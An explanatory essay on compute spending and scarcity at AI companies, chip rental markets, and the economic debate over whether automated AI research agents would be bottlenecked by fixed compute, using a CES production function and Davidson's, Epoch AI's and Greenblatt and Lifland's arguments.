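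Using compute for research can mean giving up a lot of revenue. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, nearly seven dollars for each dollar it spent on serving customers, and it says customers wanted more compute than it had. A chip used for experiments could therefore have earned money serving customers. An extra chip might have earned less than this average, though, and fees to the partners who resell Claude would have taken part of the revenue.

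Anthropic kept most of its compute for research and internal use. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the company's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that view, research compute is an investment in future models, and current revenue is a poor guide to its value.

Anthropic's total compute spending is also rising quickly. In the second quarter, the company took in $11.6 billion in revenue, or $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, so compute cost about $5.6 billion. That leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter. Epoch AI's figure for the third quarter is nearly $10 billion, so compute costs roughly tripled in six months.

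### The four uses side by side

The table lists these figures in billions of dollars. "No figure" marks an amount that neither the company nor the outside estimates list separately. OpenAI's total for 2025 is a third of its commitment for 2026, and its spending on customers in 2024 and 2025 is each year's total minus R&D. Anthropic's spending on customers includes free access to Claude.

| Company and period | Total compute | All R&D | Agents' inference | Experiments and other research | Final training | Customers |
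|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 7 | about 5 | no figure | about 4.5 | about 0.5 | about 2 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 17 | about 9, projected | no figure | no figure | no figure | about 8 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about 50, committed | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 2.33 | at least 1.20 | no figure | no figure | no figure | at most 1.14 |
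| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 8.95 | at least 5.93 | no figure | no figure | no figure | at most 3.02 |

The column for agents' inference is empty, but Anthropic's count of agents allows a rough estimate. Agents that send requests as often as SemiAnalysis's would each cost about $7,000 a year in chips if their model had 100 billion active parameters, and about $70,000 if it had a trillion. At those rates, 30,000 agents would cost between $210 million and $2.1 billion a year. Anthropic spent on R&D compute at a rate of about $11.9 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so the agents would account for 2 to 18 percent of it. If they sent a request only once every 80 seconds, their share would be about 0.3 to 3 percent. The estimate leaves out agents on Anthropic's other platforms, and the number of parameters in its models is an assumption.

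The same 30,000 agents would cost far more at list prices. At $610,000 each, the total would be more than $18 billion a year, which exceeds what Anthropic would spend on all its R&D compute in a year at its first-half rate. Anthropic says it has unmet demand from customers, so the chips that run its agents could be serving those customers instead.

OpenAI's agents could soon take up a large share of its compute budget if their use kept growing at the recent rate. If OpenAI has 1,000 researchers who each use the minimum average of $3,260 a day, their agents would cost $1.2 billion a year at list prices, or about 2 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026. Five more monthly doublings would raise the cost to $38 billion. Growth would have to slow within months unless the agents became much cheaper to run or OpenAI's budget grew much larger. The chips cost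 OpenAI less than its list prices, so it would reach the limit a few doublings later.

### Agent-hours and researcher-hours

An agent-hour measures how long an agent ran, not the quality of its work. As Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, an agent that spends eight hours on a failed task adds as much to the total as one that succeeds, so three agent-workdays don't necessarily equal the work of three additional researchers.

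According to OpenAI figures reported by TechRadar, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor training runs, but at only 25 percent of requests to write software for running and serving models.

An hour of an agent's running time can also take up some of a researcher's time. In OpenAI's data for the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Agents and researchers also do different work. A researcher may spend an hour choosing between two directions for a project, while an agent spends it watching a training run for errors.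 If both are counted as an hour of research labour, the total doesn't show which kind of work the project was short of.

The success rates also have weaknesses. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded cases where the outcome was unclear. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. The success rate could therefore stay flat even as agents get better, or rise partly because researchers have learned to choose more suitable tasks. OpenAI also counts managers and people who build research infrastructure as "researchers".

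The figures also don't show whether research is progressing faster. TechRadar notes that OpenAI's increases in activity, such as more code and more experiments, don't establish faster scientific progress on their own. A researcher with agents may run ten experiments when one well-chosen experiment would have been enough. To find out whether agents speed up research, a company would have to compare the results of similar projects with and without them, giving both the same amount of compute.

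Comparing companies is also difficult. OpenAI publishes hours and dollars, while Anthropic publishes a number of agents and a safety share, and there is no standard way to convert between them. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* relied mainly on data from OpenAI and Google to assess agents' real work, because Anthropic hadn't released data of the same detail and quality.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, but when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

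## How scarce compute is and how fast the supply grows

A chip that runs a research agent can't serve a customer or run another team's experiment at the same time. The opportunity cost of using the chip for research is the value of its best alternative use. For an AI company, this can be much higher than the price of the chip, as Anthropic's revenue from serving customers showed.

### Competition for chips inside companies

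Google designs its own AI chips, but its researchers still have to compete for them with its search and cloud businesses. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) describes Andrew Dai, who wanted to improve how Google's Gemini model understands images. He concluded that he couldn't get enough compute and left to found a company. Dai said a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work as a result.

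Google Brain, one of the two labs that became Google DeepMind, used to give researchers credits to buy chips on an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. Some researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but it shrinks while the company trains large models. According to Dai, researchers who want more compute now tend to choose short-term questions that might improve the next version of Gemini.

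Even senior researchers don't always get the compute they want. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher who had left to start his own company. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, though he may have had other reasons. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was reportedly frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research.

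Many of these accounts come from people who left Google, some of whom now run competing companies. Google also had some room to reallocate chips, since it offered Anna Goldie, another researcher, more compute to stay.

OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reported in April 2026 that use of OpenAI's API had grown from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion in late March. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was giving up some projects because it lacked compute.

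In late March, Anthropic began limiting how many tokens its customers could use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Its API was also unavailable for about 1 percent of the 90 days to 8 April, or roughly 23 hours. Cloud companies typically promise 99.99 percent availability, which would allow 13 minutes of downtime over the same period.

Other providers of coding agents, including GitHub and Windsurf, introduced limits that spring, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Anthropic temporarily doubled its customers' allowances outside peak hours, which suggests that it had spare chips at those times. Research agents that can wait until night could use such chips and displace fewer customers than agents that run at midday.

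### Rental prices

Renting a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's, cost $4.08 an hour in April 2026, up 48 percent from $2.75 two months earlier, according to Ornn, a company that tracks chip rents. The rise started from a low point. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that rents for the H100 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, fell about 23 percent below their January level in the first quarter. If $2.75 was the bottom, the January price was about $3.57, and the April price was only about 14 percent higher.

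The larger increase came later in the year. Ornn's price for the B200 peaked at nearly $10 on 8 November.

Rents for older chips are better evidence of a shortage, because they normally fall as newer chips arrive. In the year to October, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 percent, according to SemiAnalysis. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports.

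The level of these prices is less certain than their direction. In mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions with specialised AI cloud companies, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74 instead of the $2 used in the earlier calculations, the 100,000 H100s that could run a million agents would cost $2.4 billion a year, and a million more H100s for the agents' experiments would cost another $24 billion a year.

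The market eased in November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* cites an executive who said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent within weeks. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent to buy. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI and now rents out chips, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.

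The analyst firm New Street Research thought SpaceX's price cut only brought small customers close to the rates that large ones already paid, and didn't see it as a collapse, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). The B200's rental price fell to $9.07 in late November, according to SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (2026), and was back at $9.52 by 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is still more than twice the April price for a Blackwell chip.

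Rental indexes also cover only part of the market. 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* notes that their data come mostly from specialised AI cloud companies, while the largest cloud providers account for most of the demand. Leading developers get much of their compute through private long-term contracts, and a fall in hourly rents doesn't usually change the price of contracts already signed.

### Growth of supply

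Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects capital spending of up to $200 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Musk said in October that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy chips and expand its data centres.

OpenAI's compute budget has roughly tripled since 2025, but its compute may not have. If every chip it rented cost 60 percent more than the year before, the larger budget would buy only 1.9 times as many chip-hours. The real increase in compute is probably larger, because older contracts have fixed prices and newer chips do more work per hour.

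Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis that Anthropic leased from SpaceX in May 2026, has more than 220,000 chips and uses about 300 megawatts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The 1.1 million H100s that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in October 2025 would be enough for a million agents and their experiments. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would use about 1.5 gigawatts, as much as five data centres like Colossus 1.

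Power and construction limit how fast companies can add such sites. In April, the head of the cloud company Vultr said that buyers had already claimed all the power available through 2026 and that data centres took a long time to build. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, a large modern site takes years and tens of billions of dollars to build, and land, transformers and cooling equipment are among the scarce inputs. Some announced projects never open, or open much smaller than planned. Political opposition could delay others, since US lawmakers have proposed limits or pauses on new data centres.

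Memory may stay scarce for longer. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects tight supply through 2027, even though manufacturers are shifting production towards the specialised memory that AI systems use. The shortage affects research agents because memory limits how many can share a chip. Large companies can protect themselves through long-term supply agreements, which leave less for everyone else.

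The chips are also in short supply. Nvidia's list price for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation chip, rose from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000. Supply has grown faster in parts of Asia, where new US export restrictions have left some capacity unused.

In April, analysts at Bank of America expected demand for compute to exceed supply through at least 2029. The easing in November makes that forecast less certain. Even so, a company that decides today to build a new site will probably wait years to use it, so any compute it adds over the next few months has to come from chips that already exist.

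### Buying compute from others

A shortage in the market means some buyers can't get compute at the price they want to pay. A company with enough money can outbid them, so it may have all the chips its research can use.

In 2026, Anthropic made a deal for more compute in weeks instead of years because it leased a data centre that was already running. Its outages began in mid-February, and its co-founder Tom Brown visited Musk in late March to negotiate. By early May, Anthropic had leased the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, and it soon expanded the contract to include chips at a second SpaceX site. The contract costs $1.25 billion a month, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, its coding agent, and stopped lowering them at peak hours.

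IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026) reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are due to rise to about $3.1 billion a month from December. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill for the third quarter.

Smaller buyers have fared worse. For two months, one start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator couldn't find a suitable contract for 120 chips. Cloud providers that used to rent chips by the month have moved to multi-year contracts, often with 30 percent due in advance.

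Even a rich company can't always get more compute by offering more money. Meta considered supplying chips to Anthropic but decided against it for the time being, since a company may value its chips more than the rent a rival would pay. If every leading developer tries to buy compute at once, they mostly push up the price. One company can gain a larger share by outbidding others, but the industry can't get more compute until someone builds it.

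Rented chips also aren't interchangeable. Tom's Hardware reports that Colossus 1 contains several types of chip and was too inefficient for training xAI's Grok models, which made it more useful for serving Claude. In late November, Musk said that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk rents out both, so he has a reason to describe demand as strong. If he is right, small experiments are getting cheaper, while some that need thousands of tightly connected chips are getting more expensive.

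Some companies have more compute than they want. By early December, brokers said that some AI start-ups were renting out chips they had leased, including one that earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. These start-ups evidently expected to gain more from the rent than from using the chips for extra research, or they needed the cash. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks the world has built far too little computing infrastructure.

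### Taking chips from customers

A company can also give its researchers chips that now serve customers. The first chips it moves may cost it little revenue, because it can start with idle hours, free users and discounted work. Free access to Claude, for example, accounted for at most about 7 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. After that, the company has to turn away paying customers, starting with those who pay least per chip-hour, so each further chip costs it more revenue than the last.

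Some of those customers won't come back. Retool, a software company, preferred Anthropic's model but moved its agent product to OpenAI's because of the outages. A company that diverts chips from customers for a few months may lose their revenue for much longer, which would leave it less money for new chips.

According to the Axios analysis in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), chip rents rose in 2026, while token prices fell steeply after the summer, driven down by cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A chip that serves the same number of tokens now earns less, so a company gives up less revenue by using it for research. But if the company could rent the chip out instead, the opportunity cost is at least the rent, which has risen.

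### How far reallocation can go

A company that uses 10 percent of its compute to run research agents can increase that share at most tenfold without new chips, however capable the agents are. The table shows what happens if it keeps doubling the share.

| Share for agents | Agents' compute, relative to the start | Share left for other uses | Cut in other uses at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 | 90 percent | none |
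| 20 percent | 2 | 80 percent | 11 percent |
| 40 percent | 4 | 60 percent | 25 percent |
| 80 percent | 8 | 20 percent | 67 percent |
| 100 percent | 10 | 0 | 100 percent |

If customers use 30 percent of the company's compute at the start, close to the share at Anthropic in early 2026, doubling the agents' compute takes a third of the chips serving customers, and doubling it again takes the rest. The company then has four times as much compute for agents, the same amount as before for experiments and final training, and no revenue from serving models. A third doubling would take two thirds of the compute for experiments and training, so the agents would have far fewer chips to test their ideas on.

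The ceiling applies to compute, not to the number of agents, which could still grow if each agent needed less compute.

New chips let the company shift compute to its agents with much less loss to other uses. If its total compute tripled and it raised the agents' share from 10 to 30 percent, the agents would have nine times as much compute, and every other use could still more than double. But a company would probably need a year or more to triple its compute. If its agents' use of compute doubled every month, as the list-price value of agent use at OpenAI recently did, their use would reach the tenfold ceiling in a little over three months.

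## How far more researchers can speed up research when compute is fixed

Better software lets the same chips run more research agents, so a company's research labour can grow while its compute stays fixed. To work out how much the extra labour would help, economists use a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. The debate over compute bottlenecks mostly uses this one:

Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

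Y is the speed of software progress, C is experiment compute and L is research labour. Each is measured as a multiple of its present level, so all three equal 1 today. The weight α is between 0 and 1. Starting from today's levels, 1 percent more compute raises the speed by α percent, and 1 percent more labour raises it by 1 − α percent. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of figure an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same.

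The exponent ρ depends on a different elasticity, the elasticity of substitution (σ), through the equation ρ = 1 − 1/σ. This elasticity describes how easily one input replaces the other, and economists often infer it from how companies respond to prices. When compute becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about 5 percent more compute per researcher if σ is 0.5 and about 20 percent more if σ is 2.

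"Compute" means different things in different models of this kind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar formula to study how far AI labour can replace human labour across research tasks. In that paper, compute means the inference used to run the agents. The paper leaves experiment compute to future research, but acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour and therefore a bottleneck.

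### Where the ceiling comes from

Suppose C stays at 1 while L grows. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero. With σ = 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and L^ρ is 1/L. As the labour term shrinks, the speed of research, Y, approaches α^(1/ρ) but never exceeds it.

The earlier example of a ten-day round of research, with eight days of human work and two days of experiments, fits the formula with ρ = −1 and α = 0.2. The maximum speed is then 1/0.2, or five times the original. A σ above 0.5 would mean that extra researchers also find ways to need less experimenting, so the two days of experiments would shrink too.

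The table shows the speed of research for several values of σ, with compute fixed and α = 0.5.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | about 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Raising σ from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the ceiling from about 5 to 512. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = C^α × L^(1 − α), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function, and speed has no ceiling. With α = 0.5, every doubling of labour multiplies the speed by about 1.4, however much labour the company already has.

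A high ceiling may also be out of reach in practice. With σ = 0.9, a million times as much labour makes research 88 times faster, far below the ceiling of 512. With σ = 0.7, the gains shrink much sooner. One percent more labour raises the speed by 0.5 percent at the start, but by only 0.05 percent once labour has grown a thousandfold.

The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute. If α is two thirds instead of one half, the ceiling falls from about 5 to 2.6 at σ = 0.7, and from 512 to 38 at σ = 0.9. The ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so doubling a company's chips doubles the highest speed it can reach.

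### A number from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses this reasoning to argue that automating AI research alone probably wouldn't speed up AI dramatically. It starts from the idea that research needs experimental data as well as thinking. Among software fields, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that experiments matter, but accepts that it doesn't show how well labour could replace them.

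Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looked at other industries. In 2014, Oberfield and Raval estimated that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7. Epoch AI concluded that if AI research were similar, a software-only acceleration would fade out before efficiency improved tenfold.

Tom Davidson answered this argument in a 2025 Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, which he describes as rough research. The sceptic's objection is that past a certain point, more researchers can't get more out of the same chips. Davidson restates this with the production function, setting α to 0.5 and rounding the manufacturing estimate to ρ = −0.4. With these values, research could go at most about six times as fast as it does today.

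Davidson was unsure how Epoch AI had arrived at less than a tenfold improvement. His own figure is a limit on how fast research can go, while Epoch AI's is about how far software could improve before progress slowed. Other economic estimates of ρ he had heard of ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to maximum speed-ups of about 2 to 100 times.

Davidson considers all of these numbers weak evidence about AI. σ is hard to estimate, and the estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Automated research could change that ratio by a factor of thousands. In the formula, doubling labour raises the speed by 38 percent if σ is 0.7 and by 41 percent if σ is 1. A study would have trouble detecting that difference, but a σ of 0.7 limits research to about 5 times its original speed, while a σ of 1 sets no limit.

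Epoch AI doesn't dispute that the evidence is poor. It says AI research might be an unusual case with σ of 1 or more, but thinks the data from other industries should make people cautious about expecting that. Poor data alone doesn't prove Davidson right, because the true σ could be lower than the estimates as well as higher. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly at AI companies, but two versions of their model gave opposite answers.

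### Time to adapt

Some evidence points towards a higher σ. In estimates over longer periods, labour and capital tend to replace each other more easily, and the Cobb-Douglas function, with σ = 1, describes long-run growth well. Davidson cites the economist Chad Jones, who explains that a factory that suddenly gains workers has too few machines for them, but over time businesses invent production processes that suit the new mix of workers and machines.

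An AI company that suddenly gained millions of agents might likewise see little benefit at first, then reorganise its research around abundant labour. In manufacturing, this reorganisation takes years or decades, but Davidson thinks fast agents could do it in days or weeks.

Agents could draw up plans for a new research process that quickly, but the company would also have to run experiments to find out whether its new methods work. For instance, it would need to check whether tests that use little compute identify the same methods as best as tests that use a lot. If those experiments have to be large, the shortage of compute would limit the reorganisation too.

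Davidson also gives a toy example, which he tentatively credits to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, to show that labour could in principle replace compute completely. With unlimited agents, a company could have them work through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning, simulating an experiment without running it. Davidson accepts that this wouldn't be feasible. Agents also run on chips. At the earlier figure of 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, an agent that needed five tokens to work out one multiplication would use a trillion operations to replace one, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would be far better off running the experiment.

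### Smarter and faster researchers

The economic estimates describe what happens when a business adds more workers, but AI agents could also become smarter and faster. Davidson thinks this should raise estimates of σ for AI research. He cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Dan Kokotajlo, who asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as their company's top employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster.

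Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are right, the formula with σ = 0.7 and α = 0.5 must be wrong for AI research, because better staff alone would speed up research by more than the formula's maximum factor of about 5.

Smarter agents can raise the ceiling if they learn more from the same compute. An agent that writes code twice as fast only adds to L, which leaves the ceiling unchanged. But if an agent designs one experiment to answer two questions, it gets twice as much from the same chips, which raises the ceiling as an increase in C would. Agents can also save compute by stopping failed runs early, catching bugs before a run starts and predicting which ideas aren't worth testing.

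These savings may also be limited. If a company wastes half of its experiment compute, choosing experiments perfectly can at most double what it learns from each chip-hour. Much larger savings would have to come from replacing large experiments with small ones or from finding ways to train the tested models with less compute.

### The size of experiments

Davidson argues that the scarce input is the number of experiments a company can run, which grows as algorithms improve even if the company gets no more chips. Forethought's longer report on the software intelligence explosion supports this by pointing to past improvements in algorithms, which made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If this trend continued, labour and experiments would both become more abundant, and the sceptic would be wrong to assume that one input is fixed.

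Epoch AI had objected in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that progress elsewhere in software may not greatly reduce the compute that experiments need. A company may have to test changes on models nearly as large as its main ones, and it usually uses efficiency gains to make its main models more capable. Davidson considers a version of this objection in which each useful experiment takes 1 percent of the company's compute, so the company can run only 100 at a time, however efficient its software becomes.

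Davidson replies that researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the company's compute. He also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total stock of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

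The history is less clear than that, because the number of researchers also grew over those ten years, which could have hidden a slowdown. The worldwide count of large experiments may also be the wrong measure, since a leading company can keep running the same number by raising its research budget in step with the size of its training runs.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) gives a different reply. He accepts that companies don't need to keep running experiments at the largest scale, but says that the meaning of "small" has changed. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to a training run like GPT-4's, but it is enormous by the standards of a few years ago, and most outside researchers couldn't afford one.

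A large company could at first run many tests of this size at once. OpenAI had an estimated 1.1 million H100s in October 2025, enough to run 11,000 experiments at once on 100 chips each if it had used them for nothing else. A million agents sharing those chips would have one experiment for every 91 agents. With the same chips, the company could still run 11,000 tests at once years later only if useful tests didn't need more chips by then.

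### Research that needs little compute

Davidson proposes that there are several routes to better AI and only one has to work, whereas the production function treats research as only as strong as its weakest link. Besides small-scale tests and better-designed experiments, he suggests improving scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) and using models to produce training data for better models. Each route would have its own σ, and a company with abundant labour would choose the one where compute matters least. On this view, a sceptic has to show that compute blocks every route.

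Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab looked at which past improvements had depended on large amounts of compute. They traced several families of language models from about 2017 onwards and sorted their design changes into two groups: compute-independent changes, which help small models as well as large ones, and compute-dependent changes, which help only at scale and do little for small models or even harm them.

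One compute-dependent change is multi-query attention, a form of attention that uses less memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, so its value wasn't obvious until models grew.

The team also tested some of these changes on a scaled-down version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about 165 million parameters. For each change, they estimated how much extra compute the model would have needed to predict text equally well without it. Three compute-independent changes together improved the model as much as about 3.5 times the compute would have. Multi-query attention gave no gain in training at that size. Josephson estimates that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives a gain equivalent to 10 to 50 times the compute at large scale. He estimates that compute-dependent changes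 account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain over this history.

If that holds, a company would struggle to make most of its progress with tests that use little compute, but the evidence is narrow. Nearly all of the compute-dependent changes were the transformer and designs derived from it, so the 99 percent comes largely from one invention. The team ran its own tests at a single small scale and relied on published work for the larger gains. It also left out reinforcement learning, other training after the main run, and methods that improve a finished model's answers. Some of Davidson's routes fall into these areas, so the study can't show whether they would get around the shortage of compute.

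Josephson's other example is DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model built while export controls limited its developer's access to advanced chips. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Better algorithms can evidently make up for a lot of missing compute. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations work best at scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still a large amount of compute.

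### The highest speed that seems plausible

Davidson also infers ρ from the maximum possible speed-up. He asks how fast AI software would improve if a company suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers and the same chips as today. He considers a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times doubtful. With α = 0.5, a maximum of about 30 times corresponds to ρ = −0.2, or σ of about 0.83. He therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which is higher than nearly all of the economic estimates.

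This conclusion depends on his judgement about the maximum speed, which he bases on conversations with AI researchers and a list of things abundant labour could do. It also depends on his choice of α. If compute has a weight of two thirds, ρ = −0.2 gives a ceiling of about 8 instead of 32, and the same judgement about speed would require a σ of about 0.9.

Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed-up. Epoch AI offers some support for this, noting that software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming that research requires, yet scientific progress hasn't accelerated dramatically. But the formula predicts modest gains for any σ up to 1 when labour has grown only a little. Ten times as much labour makes research 2.4 times faster with σ = 0.7 and 3.2 times faster with σ = 1. Epoch AI also says that this evidence concerns how research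 tasks depend on one another and doesn't directly show whether labour can replace experiments.

### Companies with fewer and slower researchers

Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse, a company with a tenth as many researchers, or with researchers who all work at a tenth of the speed. AI progress would probably slow dramatically, which makes it easier to believe that many more researchers, working faster, would speed it up.

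In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland turn this idea into a comparison of three imaginary companies, each with 10 million H100-years of total chip time.

| Company | Researchers and engineers | Time to work | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | Nobody above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | Similar to a leading AI company |
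| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp stands for a company whose agents think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. They conclude that AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times.

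They try to keep the two steps comparable. Larger teams have more trouble dividing up work, so they make AutomatedCorp's workforce 50 times the size of NormalCorp's, but SlowCorp's a fifth the size. On their assumptions about these losses, each difference changes useful labour by a factor of about three. They also tell readers to ignore the advantage of running a single training job for many years, because a real company would have only one year.

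The comparison fails if labour matters much more below today's level than above it. Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this with a wheat farm. A hundredth of the usual water would ruin the crop, but a hundred times the usual amount wouldn't help much. The production function behaves the same way when σ is below 1. Counting only hours of work, SlowCorp has about 250 times less labour than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more. With α = 0.5 and no allowance for quality or the difficulty of dividing work, the formula gives:

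| σ | SlowCorp, compared with NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp, compared with NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 61 times slower | 4.7 times faster |
| 0.9 | 24 times slower | 22 times faster |
| 1 | 16 times slower | 50 times faster |

A sceptic can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect little from AutomatedCorp. The lower σ is, the worse SlowCorp does. In the formula, multiplying and dividing labour by the same number have equal and opposite effects only when σ is 1, so the thought experiment comes close to assuming its conclusion.

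Greenblatt and Lifland reply that nothing makes today's level of labour special. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best researchers are only as good as the median researchers at a human company. The aliens could make the same argument about wheat and water, and would wrongly conclude that researchers like ours could hardly speed up their research.

The aliens could check, though, by asking whether more chips would help them. If their researchers were too slow to use the chips they had, extra chips would barely help. At leading AI companies today, researchers compete for chips and OpenAI says that compute limits progress, so labour isn't the only scarce input. Greenblatt and Lifland are right that this doesn't show how much room for improvement remains.

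They also appeal to history. Compute for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, the year of the image-recognition model AlexNet, and 2025. Suppose research labour grew a thousandfold over the same period, so compute per researcher grew ten-thousandfold. If the two inputs had been in balance in 2012 and σ were 0.7, 1 percent more compute would now speed up research by only about 0.02 percent, and companies wouldn't be spending billions of dollars on more compute.

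This is a serious problem for a simple version of the bottleneck argument, in which C is a quantity of compute. It is a much smaller problem if C is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. That number hasn't grown ten-million-fold, and Davidson thinks it has fallen worldwide. With C defined this way, the history is compatible with a low σ, and the dispute again depends on how large experiments have to be.

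SlowCorp may also do badly partly because its circumstances change suddenly, which has little to do with σ. To use its chip time in one week, each of its 800 people would have to keep about 650,000 H100s busy, using methods developed when chips were much scarcer. A company that had always worked this way would have automated its tests and learned to run searches that need little supervision. AutomatedCorp would also face a sudden change, but its staff would have much more thinking time in which to adapt.

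### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent, and calls these numbers very tentative. He defines such an explosion as a rise in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the whole rise would have to come from more efficient software.

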